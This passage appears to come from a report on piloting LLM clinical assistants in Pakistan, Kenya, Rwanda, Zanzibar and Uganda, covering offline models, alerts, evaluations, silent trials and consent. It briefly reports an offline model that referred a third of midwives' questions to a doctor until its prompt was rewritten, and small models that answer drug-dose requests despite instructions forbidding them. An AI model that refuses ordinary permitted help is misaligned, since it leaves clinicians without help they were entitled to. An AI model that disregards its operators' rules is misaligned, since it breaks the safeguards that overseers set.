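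Mustafa and colleagues illustrate the change with one patient, who had a body mass index of 37.9 and took medicine for high blood pressure. The old flags mostly repeated her record and listed symptoms she did not have. The new ones recommended tests for diabetes, regular scans, a review of her medicines and possibly a referral to a heart specialist. The new flags are more useful but no shorter, and every recommendation adds work in a clinic with 3,000 patients a month. The team published no ratings of the new version, so it is not known whether doctors prefer it.

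### A remote server or a device that works offline

The tuned speech model ran on a rented server and GPT-4 on OpenAI's computers, so the phone had to be online for almost every step, including sending the recording, fetching the transcript and questions, creating the record and producing the flags. The hospital provided no internet access, and the devices the team supplied worked poorly in the outpatient department. Connections to the server failed often, transcripts and records arrived late, and staff grew frustrated with the repeated error messages.

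Better-equipped clinics had similar trouble. Penda Health's clinics use AI Consult inside a cloud-based EMR, which itself needs a network connection. In interviews for *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026), clinicians complained of delays when the connection dropped or the system froze. Delays can also occur when the local network is good. When Penda introduced version 2, responses slowed because so many clinics were sending requests at once. Engineers had to rewrite part of the software to bring the average response time below three seconds, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

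An assistant can also run on a tablet or laptop if its model is small enough. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that works entirely on an Android device. When a midwife types a question, a small program converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the three closest passages among 63,650 from 87 guideline documents stored on the device. A compressed version of Google's LLM Gemma 4 E4B then writes an answer that cites those passages. The installation takes up about 4.3 GB, and staff can copy it from a memory card.

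On a fast tablet with 16 GB of memory, an answer took a median of 43 seconds on the main processor and 19 seconds on the graphics chip. Ren considers anything under a minute acceptable. The cheaper devices likely in Zanzibar may take about twice as long. Ren also made these measurements before changing the instructions in a way that lengthens answers. The model needs a device with at least 6 GB of memory. A smaller version runs on 4 GB and took about 21 seconds on the main processor of the same tablet.

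The main drawback of working offline is lower-quality answers. Ren tested several models on 312 primary care cases written by Kenyan nurses, using the same instructions and stored guidelines for each. The table compares two models that fit on a tablet with one that needs a large server. "Key facts" is the average share of the facts in an expert's answer that also appeared in the model's answer.

| Model | Runs on | Key facts | Potentially harmful answers | Answers marked dangerous |
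|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B (in use) | Tablet | 28% | 15.7% | 1 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | Tablet | 35% | 31.4% | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Server | 42% | 12.5% | 0 |

Another LLM scored the answers, and Ren has not yet had clinicians check them. A further model re-examined the answers scored as dangerous. It judged the only one from Gemma 4 to be correct first aid for a choking child, and nearly all of those from Gemma 3n to be real errors. One recommended giving a newborn with jaundice the antibiotic ceftriaxone, which can lead to brain damage in such babies. Ren therefore chose Gemma 4, which was less informative but safer. That seems right for midwives who often have nobody to ask.

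However, caution can make an assistant less useful. With the original instructions, Gemma 4 answered a third of the questions by telling the midwife, in effect, to see a doctor. Ren rewrote the instructions to address the user as a clinician and to require first treatment steps before any referral. Such answers then fell to 3%, and the share of key facts it gave doubled from 14% to 28%.

The guidelines did not improve the answers on average. Gemma 4 included 33% of the key facts without them and 28% with them. Ren kept them so that midwives can check an answer against its source. The wording of a question also affects the answer. When the question described a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", the answer included named medicines and a list of tests. When the same question used the medical term, hyperemesis gravidarum, the answer included a less thorough set of tests and the advice to give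 "an antiemetic", without naming one. Two of the three passages the search found were a definition and a student exercise.

Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, took a similar approach for clinical officers in Uganda, using an ordinary laptop with 8 GB of memory and no graphics card. They tuned a model with three billion parameters on 27,000 examples. About 60% were synthetic, generated from 50 handwritten case templates covering diseases common in East Africa. The assistant first suggests further questions to ask the patient, then suggests tests, and gives a likely diagnosis only after the clinician has entered the results.

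Each stage takes about 46 seconds, so three stages would take more than two minutes. Walusimbi and colleagues estimate that a clinical officer in rural eastern Uganda may see 80 to 120 patients a day, with less than five minutes for each. The assistant is therefore realistic only for the occasional difficult case. Clinicians can save time when a similar patient arrives by reusing a stored assessment they have already checked, clearly labelled as an old one.

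In a test of ten cases, the model ranked the right diagnosis first in eight and among its top three in all ten. Ten cases are far too few, as the team acknowledges, and the 95% confidence interval for the eight-in-ten result runs from 49% to 94%. The cases came from the same templates as much of the training material, so real patients will probably be harder to diagnose. When choosing medical tests, the model matched the expected answer only 20% of the time, although the scoring counted some reasonable alternatives as wrong.

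Neither offline assistant has been tested in a formal field study. A funding delay stopped the planned test with midwives in Zanzibar, and in Uganda two clinicians on the team are informally testing the laptop system while they prepare a larger study. Ren has not measured battery drain or overheating, either of which could make a tablet unusable on a hot ward. Both systems accept only typed English, and MAM-AI lost its Swahili option because Ren had not tested it for safety. They cannot replace the Pakistani app, which has to transcribe speech and keep a record.

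Offline software is also harder to supervise. Aletheia sends nothing out, which protects patients' privacy, but nobody at the centre can see a run of bad advice or correct it quickly. Penda's managers can examine every response from AI Consult. A hospital with an offline system would need someone to collect records from the devices regularly.

A hospital can use different arrangements for different tasks, and some tasks are better kept away from the LLM altogether. Walusimbi and colleagues' software uses ordinary code to block requests for drug doses before they reach the model, because a small model will usually answer them even when its instructions forbid it. In a trial of 21 requests, the code made no mistakes. Ordinary code could also check the red flags in Pakistan. Comparing a blood pressure of 150/95 with 140/90 takes one line of code and gives the same result every time. Since the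 nurse types in the reading, the phone can show a warning without a connection.

The hospital could also run a larger model on its own computer and make it available throughout the building over a wireless network, without internet access. When Ren ran models of different sizes without guidelines, the share of potentially harmful or dangerous answers fell from 16% for the tablet model to between 6% and 9% for models about seven times as large, and the answers became much more complete. Even larger models were no better. The computer would need steady power and someone able to repair it, and Ren ran these models only on a research computing cluster.

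### Advice on request or automatic advice

Penda has tried both ways of delivering advice in the same clinics. Version 1 of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button in the EMR. The clinician then picked one of four prompts, which are fixed instructions sent to the LLM with the patient's notes. One produced a full consultation of several paragraphs, another a summary of at most one paragraph, and a third a treatment plan for the diagnosis. The fourth, added in September, gave feedback on the notes themselves. Penda created the summary after clinicians complained that the full consultation was too long, and it soon became the most used prompt, with 61% of all requests against 15% for the full consultation.

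Clinicians used the button in 4% of visits at the start and 47% eight months later. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, which covers July to September 2024, reports 36,670 uses in 78,366 consultations (46.8%). In September, clinicians used the tool in 80.6% of consultations at the Kangemi clinic and 40.7% at Umoja 2. All the clinics had the same software, so the difference must come from the staff, the managers, the patients or the equipment, and a pilot in one clinic could have given either figure. Penda later reported uptake of about 60% of visits, which shows how much uptake figures depend on the period and the kinds of visit included.

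To find the reasons, Obong'o and colleagues interviewed and observed 42 staff, including 26 clinical officers and ten managers, at eight clinics chosen to include both high and low use. Many clinicians skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. Eighteen of those interviewed relied on it for a range of tasks, ten used it occasionally to confirm a decision, and six kept it for complex or unclear cases. Nine thought it made consultations longer because they had to enter more detail and wait for the answer. Thirteen found that it saved time because they no longer had to go from room to room looking for a colleague. Seven had at first been sceptical or afraid, with fears that included losing their jobs, but said that training and help from colleagues changed their minds.

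Obong'o and colleagues conclude that a button for requesting help fails where clinicians are overconfident, because someone who is sure of a wrong diagnosis has no reason to press it. This is plausible, but the interviews could not test it, since nobody checked whether the visits without AI Consult contained mistakes that it would have caught. The clinicians' own ratings can't test it either, because they all came from visits in which the clinician had chosen to ask. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, but they rated only 31%. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had requested the full consultation, and in 62% of them found no resulting change to the notes.

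NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case that illustrates the argument for automatic advice. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow box on her screen displayed advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. With version 1, she probably would not have clicked the button for advice about a cold. One case does not show how often automatic advice catches a missed diagnosis, or how often it leads clinicians to refer healthy babies to specialists.

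Version 2, introduced in January 2025, checks the notes automatically. It runs whenever the clinician fills in an important field, such as the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on. The EMR then sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell is an alert that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they can still leave the decision unchanged.

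Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. At first the check ran only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. In the Pakistani app, red flags come after the record and the extra questions, which could cause the same awkwardness. Penda's check had another fault. When a clinician acknowledged a red alert while still typing in the next field, the click started a new check on unfinished notes, which led to another red alert. Engineers stopped acknowledgements from triggering checks.

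The first design also showed nothing when it found no problem, so clinicians sat waiting in case a warning was on its way. Showing a green tick solved that. Penda also chose GPT-4o for its speed over models that reason for longer before answering, because advice that arrives after the decision is of little use even if it is better.

The hardest part was deciding what deserves a red alert, which is reserved for serious danger. If an assistant interrupts too often, staff stop reading its warnings, a problem known as alert fatigue. Penda set the thresholds by giving the LLM examples of each colour. Missing vital signs always triggered a red alert, since a clinician can hardly choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. Gaps in the patient's history triggered far too many red alerts, so Penda relaxed that rule. The missing details were often reasonable to ask about, but collecting them all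 would have changed consultations more than the clinics could manage. Even after these adjustments, red alerts were still frequent, with at least one in 45% of visits by clinicians who had the tool early in the study and 35% towards the end.

Clinicians didn't always act on automatic advice. Penda measured this with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one field was still red. For comparison, it ran the tool invisibly for clinicians without access to it and recorded the alerts they would have seen. After the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts. After Penda appointed an experienced user in each clinic to coach colleagues and told clinicians how their rate compared with everyone else's, the rate fell substantially.

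Managers should use this measure with care, because the rate rises when a clinician rightly overrules a bad alert and falls when a clinician adds the expected words to the notes without examining the patient. Ranking staff by the rate rewards agreement with the LLM, which is dangerous when the LLM is wrong.

Version 2 also demands more of a clinic than version 1. Penda's tool makes over 8,000 requests a day for roughly 1,000 visits, or about eight per visit, and every one needs a connection. The fee is a smaller obstacle, as a response from version 1 cost only about half a US cent. It matters more that clinicians write their notes while the patient is in the room. Some at Penda had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicines, and the coaches had to change that habit. A ward with paper notes and bedside rounds has no field to trigger a check. The closest equivalent is probably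 the moment when a nurse enters vital signs on a tablet.

### Guidelines, stock, altitude and abbreviations

Version 1 used a general LLM with no additional training on Kenyan patients and no stored Kenyan guidelines. Penda relied on written instructions that described the setting, but found that very long instructions made the answers less accurate and less flexible, so adding every local rule to the prompt was not a solution.

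The physicians who reviewed the 1,469 visits judged that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines, but found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4%. Several of these errors occurred because the LLM lacked small pieces of local knowledge that any Kenyan clinician has. It read "FGC", which in these notes means "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi lies at about 1,800 metres, where somewhat lower readings are normal.

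Clinicians interviewed by Obong'o and colleagues also reported that the LLM mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. It recommended medicines that are not sold in Kenya and tests that clinics of that size do not perform, they said, and its advice on fluids for dehydration and on diabetes medicines differed slightly from the national protocol. They blamed some poor advice on its failure to consider which antibiotics no longer work locally.

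The reviewers' 99% and the clinicians' complaints can both be right. Even if only one answer in a hundred contains an error of this kind, a clinician who uses the tool ten times a day will meet one within weeks, and an obvious mistake about a familiar cough syrup is easy to remember. The research team suspects that such mistakes also led clinicians to ignore good advice. The interviews support this, but nobody has measured how much of the ignored advice these mistakes explain.

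Abbreviations take the least work to fix, because a list like the Pakistani dictionary takes a few days to compile from old notes. To correct for altitude, a programmer can write an adjusted normal range into the code once for each site. Penda put a summary of the Kenyan guidelines and details of its clinics into the prompt for version 2. It then used clinicians' complaints from the first month to remove requests for tests that the clinics did not offer.

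MAM-AI stores whole guidelines on the device, which gives the LLM more detail but also brings in foreign advice. Ren's collection combines Tanzanian and Zanzibari documents with British and international ones, and some of them contradict each other. An assistant that finds a British passage first may recommend a treatment that the national protocol excludes. The team would have to mark which source takes precedence, or leave out the British documents where a national one exists.

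Training data can also reflect medicine in a different country from the one where the assistant is used. The tap-based app that doctors tried in two Pakistani hospitals in 2021 had learned which symptoms go with which diseases mainly from American hospital notes and insurance claims. Walusimbi and colleagues avoided this by writing cases for East African diseases, but they based the likelihood of each diagnosis in those cases on their judgement, not on counts of real patients.

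Medicine stock is the most difficult to handle because it can change from one week to the next. An assistant that mentions only what is on the shelf could omit a treatment the patient might buy in town or receive at a larger hospital. It is more useful to name the recommended medicine, say that the pharmacy has run out, and give the alternative in the national guideline. This works only if somebody, most likely the pharmacist, updates the stock list whenever a medicine runs out or arrives. If nobody has time for that, the assistant should leave out stock, because staff will trust the list even when it is out of date.

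## Testing before live use

A team can test most of its design choices before the tool affects patient care. Clinicians can grade the LLM's answers to written questions, the software can run during real consultations with its output hidden, and staff can try out the screens while an observer takes notes. These tests can screen out a bad tool before a live pilot, but a tool that passes them still needs to be piloted.

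### Questions from Rwandan and Kenyan health workers

In December 2024, Rutunda and colleagues trained 101 Rwandan community health workers in one-day workshops and asked each for at least 60 questions over the next three weeks. The workers recorded the questions by voice in Kinyarwanda. Each recording described a typical patient in a set order: the situation, the background, the worker's assessment, the action taken, and the question for a clinician. Six nurses screened all 7,143 submissions and rejected 1,534, leaving a final set of 5,609. Linguists then corrected the automatic transcripts and English translations of that set.

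Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses answered questions in writing, as they might for a telephone advice service, and five LLMs answered the same questions. Six senior doctors rated the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 measures, including agreement with medical consensus, missing information, possible harm and understanding of local conditions. Two doctors scored each answer separately, then discussed any scores more than one point apart. The team dropped 18 questions on which the doctors could not resolve their differences.

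The Kenyan cases came from the nurses in PATH's workshops. Mwaniki and colleagues sampled 507 cases, taking up to 46 from each of 12 areas such as child health, surgery and mental health. This ensures that rarer emergencies are included, but the average score does not reflect an ordinary day's mix of patients. Fifty-one medical graduates, just over half with less than a year's experience, wrote the clinicians' answers by hand, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each case. Six family physicians rated the answers in pairs, on much the same 11 measures, without being told whether a person or an LLM had written them. When two scores differed by one point, the lower one counted.

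In both countries, the LLMs scored higher than the clinicians. The table gives the average scores from Kenya for eight of the measures. A score of 5 is always the best.

| Measure | Clinicians | Five LLMs (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| No important omissions | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
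| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Clear communication | 3.95 | 4.65–4.80 |
| No irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| No demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

In Rwanda, Gemini-2-Flash averaged 4.56 across all 11 measures for answers in English, followed by GPT-4o at 4.53, o3-mini at 4.49, DeepSeek R1 at 4.16 and Meditron-70B at 3.99. Gemini-2-Flash scored on average 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. When the questions and answers were in Kinyarwanda, four of the models scored an average of 0.15 points lower but still did better than the clinicians. Meditron, the only model built specifically for medicine, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. A hospital that works in a local language should therefore test every candidate in that language, including those sold as medical models.

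### How far to trust the ratings

Some of the gap between clinicians and LLMs comes from differences in the task. In Kenya, clinicians had to answer as if advising a front-line nurse, while the LLMs' instructions began by giving them the role of a professor of primary healthcare. The clinicians wrote a median of 100 words, compared with medians of 377 to 1,015 for the models. A clinician who leaves out what any nurse already knows will lose marks for omission, and Mwaniki and colleagues warn that the two tasks were not equivalent.

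Raters may also prefer long answers. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on answers to the Rwandan questions and found that human raters favoured longer answers only slightly. Length alone therefore probably explains little of the gap, although a long answer has room for more correct advice. Nurses may not read long answers, however. An answer of 1,015 words takes about four minutes to read, and the doctors in the Pakistan maternity pilot would not read long explanations of red flags.

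The Kenyan raters often disagreed with each other. Their agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, depending on the measure and on who had written the answer. This statistic falls when scores bunch near the top, so the raters probably disagreed less than it suggests. A gap of more than a point between clinicians and LLMs is too large to be explained by this disagreement. The ranking of the five LLMs is much less certain, and differences of a tenth of a point are too small for a hospital to base its choice on.

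Average scores are also a poor guide to rare, dangerous answers. If raters find no dangerous answers among 500, the upper 95% limit for the true rate is still about 0.6% (by a standard rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of answers). In a department with 3,000 patients a month, at one answer per patient, that could mean up to 18 dangerous answers a month. A team can learn more from 500 questions by including many cases in which a wrong answer could kill, such as a convulsion in late pregnancy or a newborn who has stopped feeding, and by reporting dangerous answers separately from the average.

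Expert ratings are expensive. Raters in the Rwandan study earned $9.17 for each question-and-answer pair, while an LLM-written answer cost less than half a US cent. Rutunda and colleagues calculated that checking one question every working day for each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the raters' fee.

Williams and colleagues tested whether five LLMs could rate answers in place of clinicians. Even the most expensive cost 75 times less than a clinician, but the best, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the human raters on only four of the 11 measures. Combining several models raised this to five. GPT-5 gave harsher ratings than the clinicians, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more lenient ones. None of the LLMs detected demographic bias in about 3,000 answers, although some of the clinicians did. Most of the LLMs were also less accurate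 in Kinyarwanda.

An LLM rater is still useful for comparing two versions of the same assistant, because its harshness or leniency affects both, but its scores are poor evidence of whether either version is safe enough. Ren used an LLM to score offline models, so those tests are better evidence of which model is safer than of how often each one gives harmful advice.

More specific questions might make automatic rating more reliable. Williams and colleagues compare their results with OpenAI's HealthBench, in which clinicians write a list of requirements for each case and the rater marks each one as met or not met. On HealthBench, an LLM matched the physicians on all 34 criteria. A hospital can write its own lists. For a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 170/110, the list might include "treats the case as an emergency" and "names a medicine that the hospital stocks". A junior doctor could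 also mark answers against the list, which would free consultants to write the lists.

### Why written questions flatter a model

Someone who writes a good question has already done much of the clinical work. The Rwandan health workers were told to include details such as the patient's age and sex, to speak clearly and to record in a quiet place. Nurses then rejected questions that lacked enough information for a sound answer, as well as recordings that were inaudible or in the wrong format. They did not record their reasons, so nobody knows how many of the 1,534 rejections were for missing information. The clinicians in Kenya also removed incomplete cases.

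Screening out incomplete questions is reasonable in a test of medical knowledge, but a live assistant will also receive them. A team that collects its own questions should keep the incomplete ones for a second test, which checks whether the assistant asks for the missing fact.

*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an LLM diagnoses patients when it has to collect the facts itself. The study turned 1,000 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The LLM starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for coming. It can then question a simulated patient, who answers only what it asks, or request an examination or test. Results come from the original case, so they are unavailable for anything the real doctors didn't do. After at most 50 questions and requests, the LLM has to give a diagnosis.

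Every model was less accurate in this setting than when it received the full written case. The models that asked more precise questions lost less accuracy, and weaker models closed much of the gap with the strongest when the right questions had been asked. The cases include rare diseases with full hospital investigations, so the size of the loss may differ for a child with malaria in a district hospital. The same problem still applies there, because assistants like those in Kenya and Pakistan work from what the clinician has asked and written down, so the LLM doesn't receive a symptom that nobody asks about.

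A small team can test how missing information affects an assistant's accuracy without using simulated patients. *MedClarify* (2026) removed one kind of information at a time from written cases, such as the symptoms, laboratory findings or past medical history, and the diagnostic accuracy of the LLM Llama-3.3-70B fell. A hospital could do the same with 50 of its own cases, deleting one at a time the items its staff most often leave out. The items whose removal lowers accuracy most are the ones that deserve a warning when they are missing.

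Cases taken from old patient files can make a model look more accurate than it is, because the person who wrote them may have known the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four LLMs different versions of the records of 1,053 American emergency patients and asked them to choose the most likely of 50 diagnosis groups. The models were right 25.4% of the time when given the information recorded on arrival and the patient's earlier medical history. Their accuracy rose to 39.7% with a summary of the kind test designers use, written from later notes, and to 45.3% with the history from the discharge summary.

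Deleting the names of diseases from every version did not reduce the gap. Other words also reveal the diagnosis, such as "melena", the black stool that suggests bleeding in the gut. Some of the gap is legitimate, since a patient tells the doctor things that the arrival record leaves out, and Zhu and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The models were also small and ran on local computers. A hospital building test cases from its files should still copy the admission notes as they stood before the diagnosis was known and leave out the discharge summary.

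Information can also get lost between the user and the LLM. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, people without medical training described written scenarios to one of three LLMs. The LLMs named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, significantly less often than when they received the scenario directly. Even when the LLM named a relevant condition, users did not always include it in their final answer. Clinicians would probably describe a case better, but community health workers may not. Experts who read only the notes may also miss information that was lost. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues found that reviewers of the notes preferred the care plans revised with an LLM's help, while physicians who had seen the same patients noticed little or no improvement.

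### Running the tool silently

A silent test closes part of this gap. The software receives real patients' data in the place where staff will eventually use it, but nobody treating those patients sees the output. PATH announced a silent test designed by Menon and colleagues for two Rwandan districts in *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025).

According to the protocol, 100 community health workers use phones to record a total of 800 ordinary consultations. Software transcribes each recording and translates it into English, and GPT-4 then decides whether the patient needs referral, lists five possible diagnoses and proposes a plan. The worker treats the patient as usual. Panels of three general practitioners judge from the transcript alone whether the worker's decision and the LLM's decision were appropriate. They judge both again once they know how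 the patient was after 5 or 14 days, because a patient's outcome doesn't always reflect whether the decision was reasonable when it was made.

Independent Kinyarwanda speakers also check the speech software by listening to a random 20% of the recordings, and an error rate of 15% or more triggers a review of whether to continue. The team uses the first 10 to 20 transcripts only to adjust the LLM's instructions and excludes them from the result, so that the LLM is not tested on the cases used to improve it.

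This design limits what a hospital could learn in two ways. The panel knows only what was said aloud, so if the worker forgets to ask about a stiff neck, neither the panel nor the LLM will have that information. The study also excludes emergencies and patients who cannot speak. A ward version would have to include them, because they are among the patients for whom a hospital most needs good advice.

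A silent test can also measure how often the connection fails, how long answers take in the busiest hour and how many warnings staff would have received per shift. Penda's managers found out only in live use that red alerts appeared in more than a third of visits. A few weeks of silent testing would have given them an early estimate. A silent test cannot show how staff react to the advice, because they never see it.

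*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that there is no agreed way to run a silent test. Adelaide University's summary of the review, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), reports that some teams measured things of no clinical use and others did not report how the software performed in the clinic. A hospital has to decide in advance what to do if the software correctly identifies a patient in danger while its output is hidden from staff. The safest approach is for a named doctor to read the most serious warnings the same day and act on them. This makes the test slightly less silent, but otherwise those warnings would go unread until the study ends.

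### Seven users and ten minutes a patient

Usability testing checks whether staff can use the tool, which a silent test does not. Mustafa and colleagues randomly selected seven health professionals from the gynaecology department, none of whom had used a phone app for patient records. Each received an introduction and then worked through eight tasks on site while thinking aloud. Two members of the team ran the sessions and could check their notes against video and screen recordings.

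| Task | Completed | Average time (seconds) | Requests for help per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create an account | 100% | 59.2 | 0.67 |
| Find the patient | 100% | 18.7 | 0.14 |
| Record the medical history | 85.7% | 153 | 1.2 |
| Go to the screen for the plan | 100% | 13.3 | 0.25 |
| Check transcripts and answer questions about unclear words | 100% | 103 | 0 |
| Check and edit the record | 100% | 63.5 | 0.5 |
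| Answer the additional medical questions | 50% | 203.5 | 1 |
| Read the red flags | 100% | 55.7 | 0.6 |

In the test, one doctor failed to complete the medical history because she overlooked the field for the date of the last menstrual period, which was labelled only "LMP". Users who had just been dictating tended to miss fields that needed tapping. The team easily fixed the label by replacing it with a full instruction. They also removed unnecessary screens and cut down on repeated questions.

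Afterwards, the participants completed the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-statement questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The average was 76, with individual scores from 65 to 85. This is a good result, since products usually average about 68, but the scale measures how easy people found the app, not how long it took them.

The task times are less encouraging. Leaving out account creation, which each user does only once, the other seven tasks take about 610 seconds in total, or some ten minutes per patient. For 3,000 patients a month, that is about 500 hours of staff time, or two and a half full-time staff if the clinic opens eight hours a day for 25 days.

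This estimate is rough. All seven were first-time users, and talking while working slowed them down further. Returning patients also need only two of the six sections of the record. But the timed tasks include dictation for only one section, the medical history, and leave out the nurse's entry of vital signs, so a complete first visit could take longer. The app would also replace some writing on the paper card, which nobody timed. A better test would have each person record ten patients in a row and use the times for the last three, then time the same staff filling in the card.

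Even rough figures help with design. The additional medical questions took up a third of the ten minutes, so removing them would cut the time to under seven minutes a patient and save about 170 hours a month. A team with these numbers could keep only the two or three most important questions, such as the husband's blood group, and have the nurse ask them or collect the answers in the waiting room.

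Testing with seven people is enough to find common problems. If a fault affects one user in three, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the seven will encounter it. If it affects one in 20, the chance is only 30%. Finding rarer faults, which can be the dangerous ones, takes more users or the live pilot.

### Testing again after a change of model

Developers often replace the LLM in an assistant because the supplier withdraws it or a new one is better or cheaper. Test results from one model are weak evidence of how the next will perform, so Mustafa and colleagues ran their 50 most recent patient records through four newer models and counted the fields each filled in correctly.

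| Section of the record | Fields | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 147 | 99.3% | 96.6% | 95.9% | 81.0% |
| Social and economic history | 270 | 92.2% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 87.8% |
| Family history | 480 | 97.3% | 95.4% | 97.7% | 92.5% |
| Past pregnancies | 840 | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.1% |
| Present pregnancy | 850 | 94.9% | 95.1% | 95.6% | 92.8% |
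| Medical history | 1,568 | 96.4% | 96.1% | 96.2% | 94.2% |
| All fields | 4,155 | 96.4% | 96.4% | 96.9% | 93.6% |

With about 83 fields per patient, an accuracy of 96.4% means about three wrong fields per record, and 93.6% means more than five. The differences among the best three models are too small to matter with only 50 patients. A more serious difference appeared in the plan for the patient's care, where DeepSeek-V3.2 filled in 28 of 147 fields wrongly and GPT-5 only one. The plan makes up less than 4% of all fields, so a very poor result there hardly affects the total. A hospital should set a minimum accuracy for each section, with the highest minimums for sections that determine treatment.

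The same researcher answered every model's questions about unclear words, using correct transcripts. This made the comparison fair to the models but easier than real use, where a hurried doctor types shorter answers and makes mistakes. The team scored only the record, so the results do not show whether a new model would raise the same red flags. The team could not include several LLMs specialised in medicine because those models were unable to ask clarifying questions in ordinary language.

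The same caution applies to smaller changes. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering a new validation after any change to the model, instructions, knowledge sources or interface. That advice is for laboratories, but Ren's experience with midwives' questions supports it. Rewriting the instructions, with the same model, doubled the share of key facts that the answers included.

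A small hospital should have a fixed test that one person can run in a day. It could consist of 50 to 100 recordings, used with patients' consent, with correct transcripts, records and red flags, plus the cases behind every serious mistake found so far, such as "sugar" read as something other than diabetes. Nobody should use these cases to write the assistant's instructions, because the test would then no longer show how well the assistant handles new cases. Because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time, each case should run several times. The old model should stay in service until the new one has passed. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the hospital should ask for a fixed version or repeat the test every month.

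## Running a live pilot

A live pilot begins when the tool's output can first affect a patient's care. The table lists what a hospital needs by then, roughly in the order it would arrange them. It compares the Pakistan maternity pilot described by Mustafa and colleagues with the Kenyan trial of AI Consult by Agweyu and colleagues.

| Needed by the first day | Pakistan maternity pilot | Kenyan trial |
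|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval | The hospital's review board | Amref Health Africa's ethics committee |
| Government permission | None described | Two counties and the national research commission |
| Consent | Staff and patients | Staff and patients, in writing |
| Data protection | Anonymised data, stored securely | Names, contact details and identity numbers removed before the LLM received the notes |
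| Responsible clinician | The treating doctor, with a consultant overseeing the pilot | The treating clinical officer |
| Fallback | The paper antenatal card | The same EMR without AI Consult |
| Way to report harm | None described | Serious events reported within 48 hours |
| Power to stop | None described | An independent safety board could recommend it |

### Permissions and consent

The Kenyan team needed authorisation from Nairobi and Kiambu counties, where the clinics are, and from the National Commission for Science, Technology and Innovation. For the earlier rollout of the same tool, Penda also had approval from the Ministry of Health and the Digital Health Agency. The Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices in Kenya, ruled that AI Consult lay outside its remit, so it did not review the software. Ethics committees mainly judge whether a study treats its participants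 properly, and few could check an LLM's instructions or alert thresholds. Regulators elsewhere may decide differently, so a hospital should get a written ruling from its own before setting a start date.

In the trial, research assistants asked patients for written consent before the consultation and told them that clinicians would use an AI tool. Patients aged 12 to 18 gave their own agreement in addition to a guardian's consent. The team excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment or could not consent because of impaired mental capacity.

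The earlier rollout was less strict about consent. The ethics committee accepted the general form that Penda's patients already sign, because the researchers used only routine records with identifiers removed. Patients had agreed to the form in 78% of the eligible visits, and the study left out the rest. But the form covered only follow-up calls and research on patients' data. Penda switched the tool on by clinician, not by patient, so it presumably also ran in visits with patients who had not agreed.

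Neither approach suits a ward, where a woman may arrive convulsing and unable to consent. The hospital should ask the ethics committee in advance whether a relative can consent for her. If no relative can, it should leave the tool off.

### Patient data

It is easy to remove the name field from a record, but clinicians can also write names in their notes. Penda trains them not to. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that Penda's staff still found possible identifiers in about five of every 10,000 notes they checked from the earlier rollout. At 1,000 visits a day, that is about one note every two days. Penda removed these details from the research data, but the notes had probably already gone to the LLM.

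Dictation is harder to protect because the recording contains the patient's details before any software can remove them. In Pakistan, the records were later found to contain a misspelled husband's name, which suggests that staff spoke names into the phone. The research team made its own transcripts internally for privacy, but the original recordings still went to a rented server. Staff should identify patients only by record number when dictating, and the hospital should agree with the supplier on when it will delete recordings.

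### Responsibility and fallback

In both countries, the clinician treating the patient made every decision and could ignore the tool. In the Pakistani department, the consultant who hears the doctor's summary could add a second check by asking which red flags the doctor had accepted or dismissed. Where nurses lead a ward at night, the hospital needs to name the person they should call when they doubt a warning.

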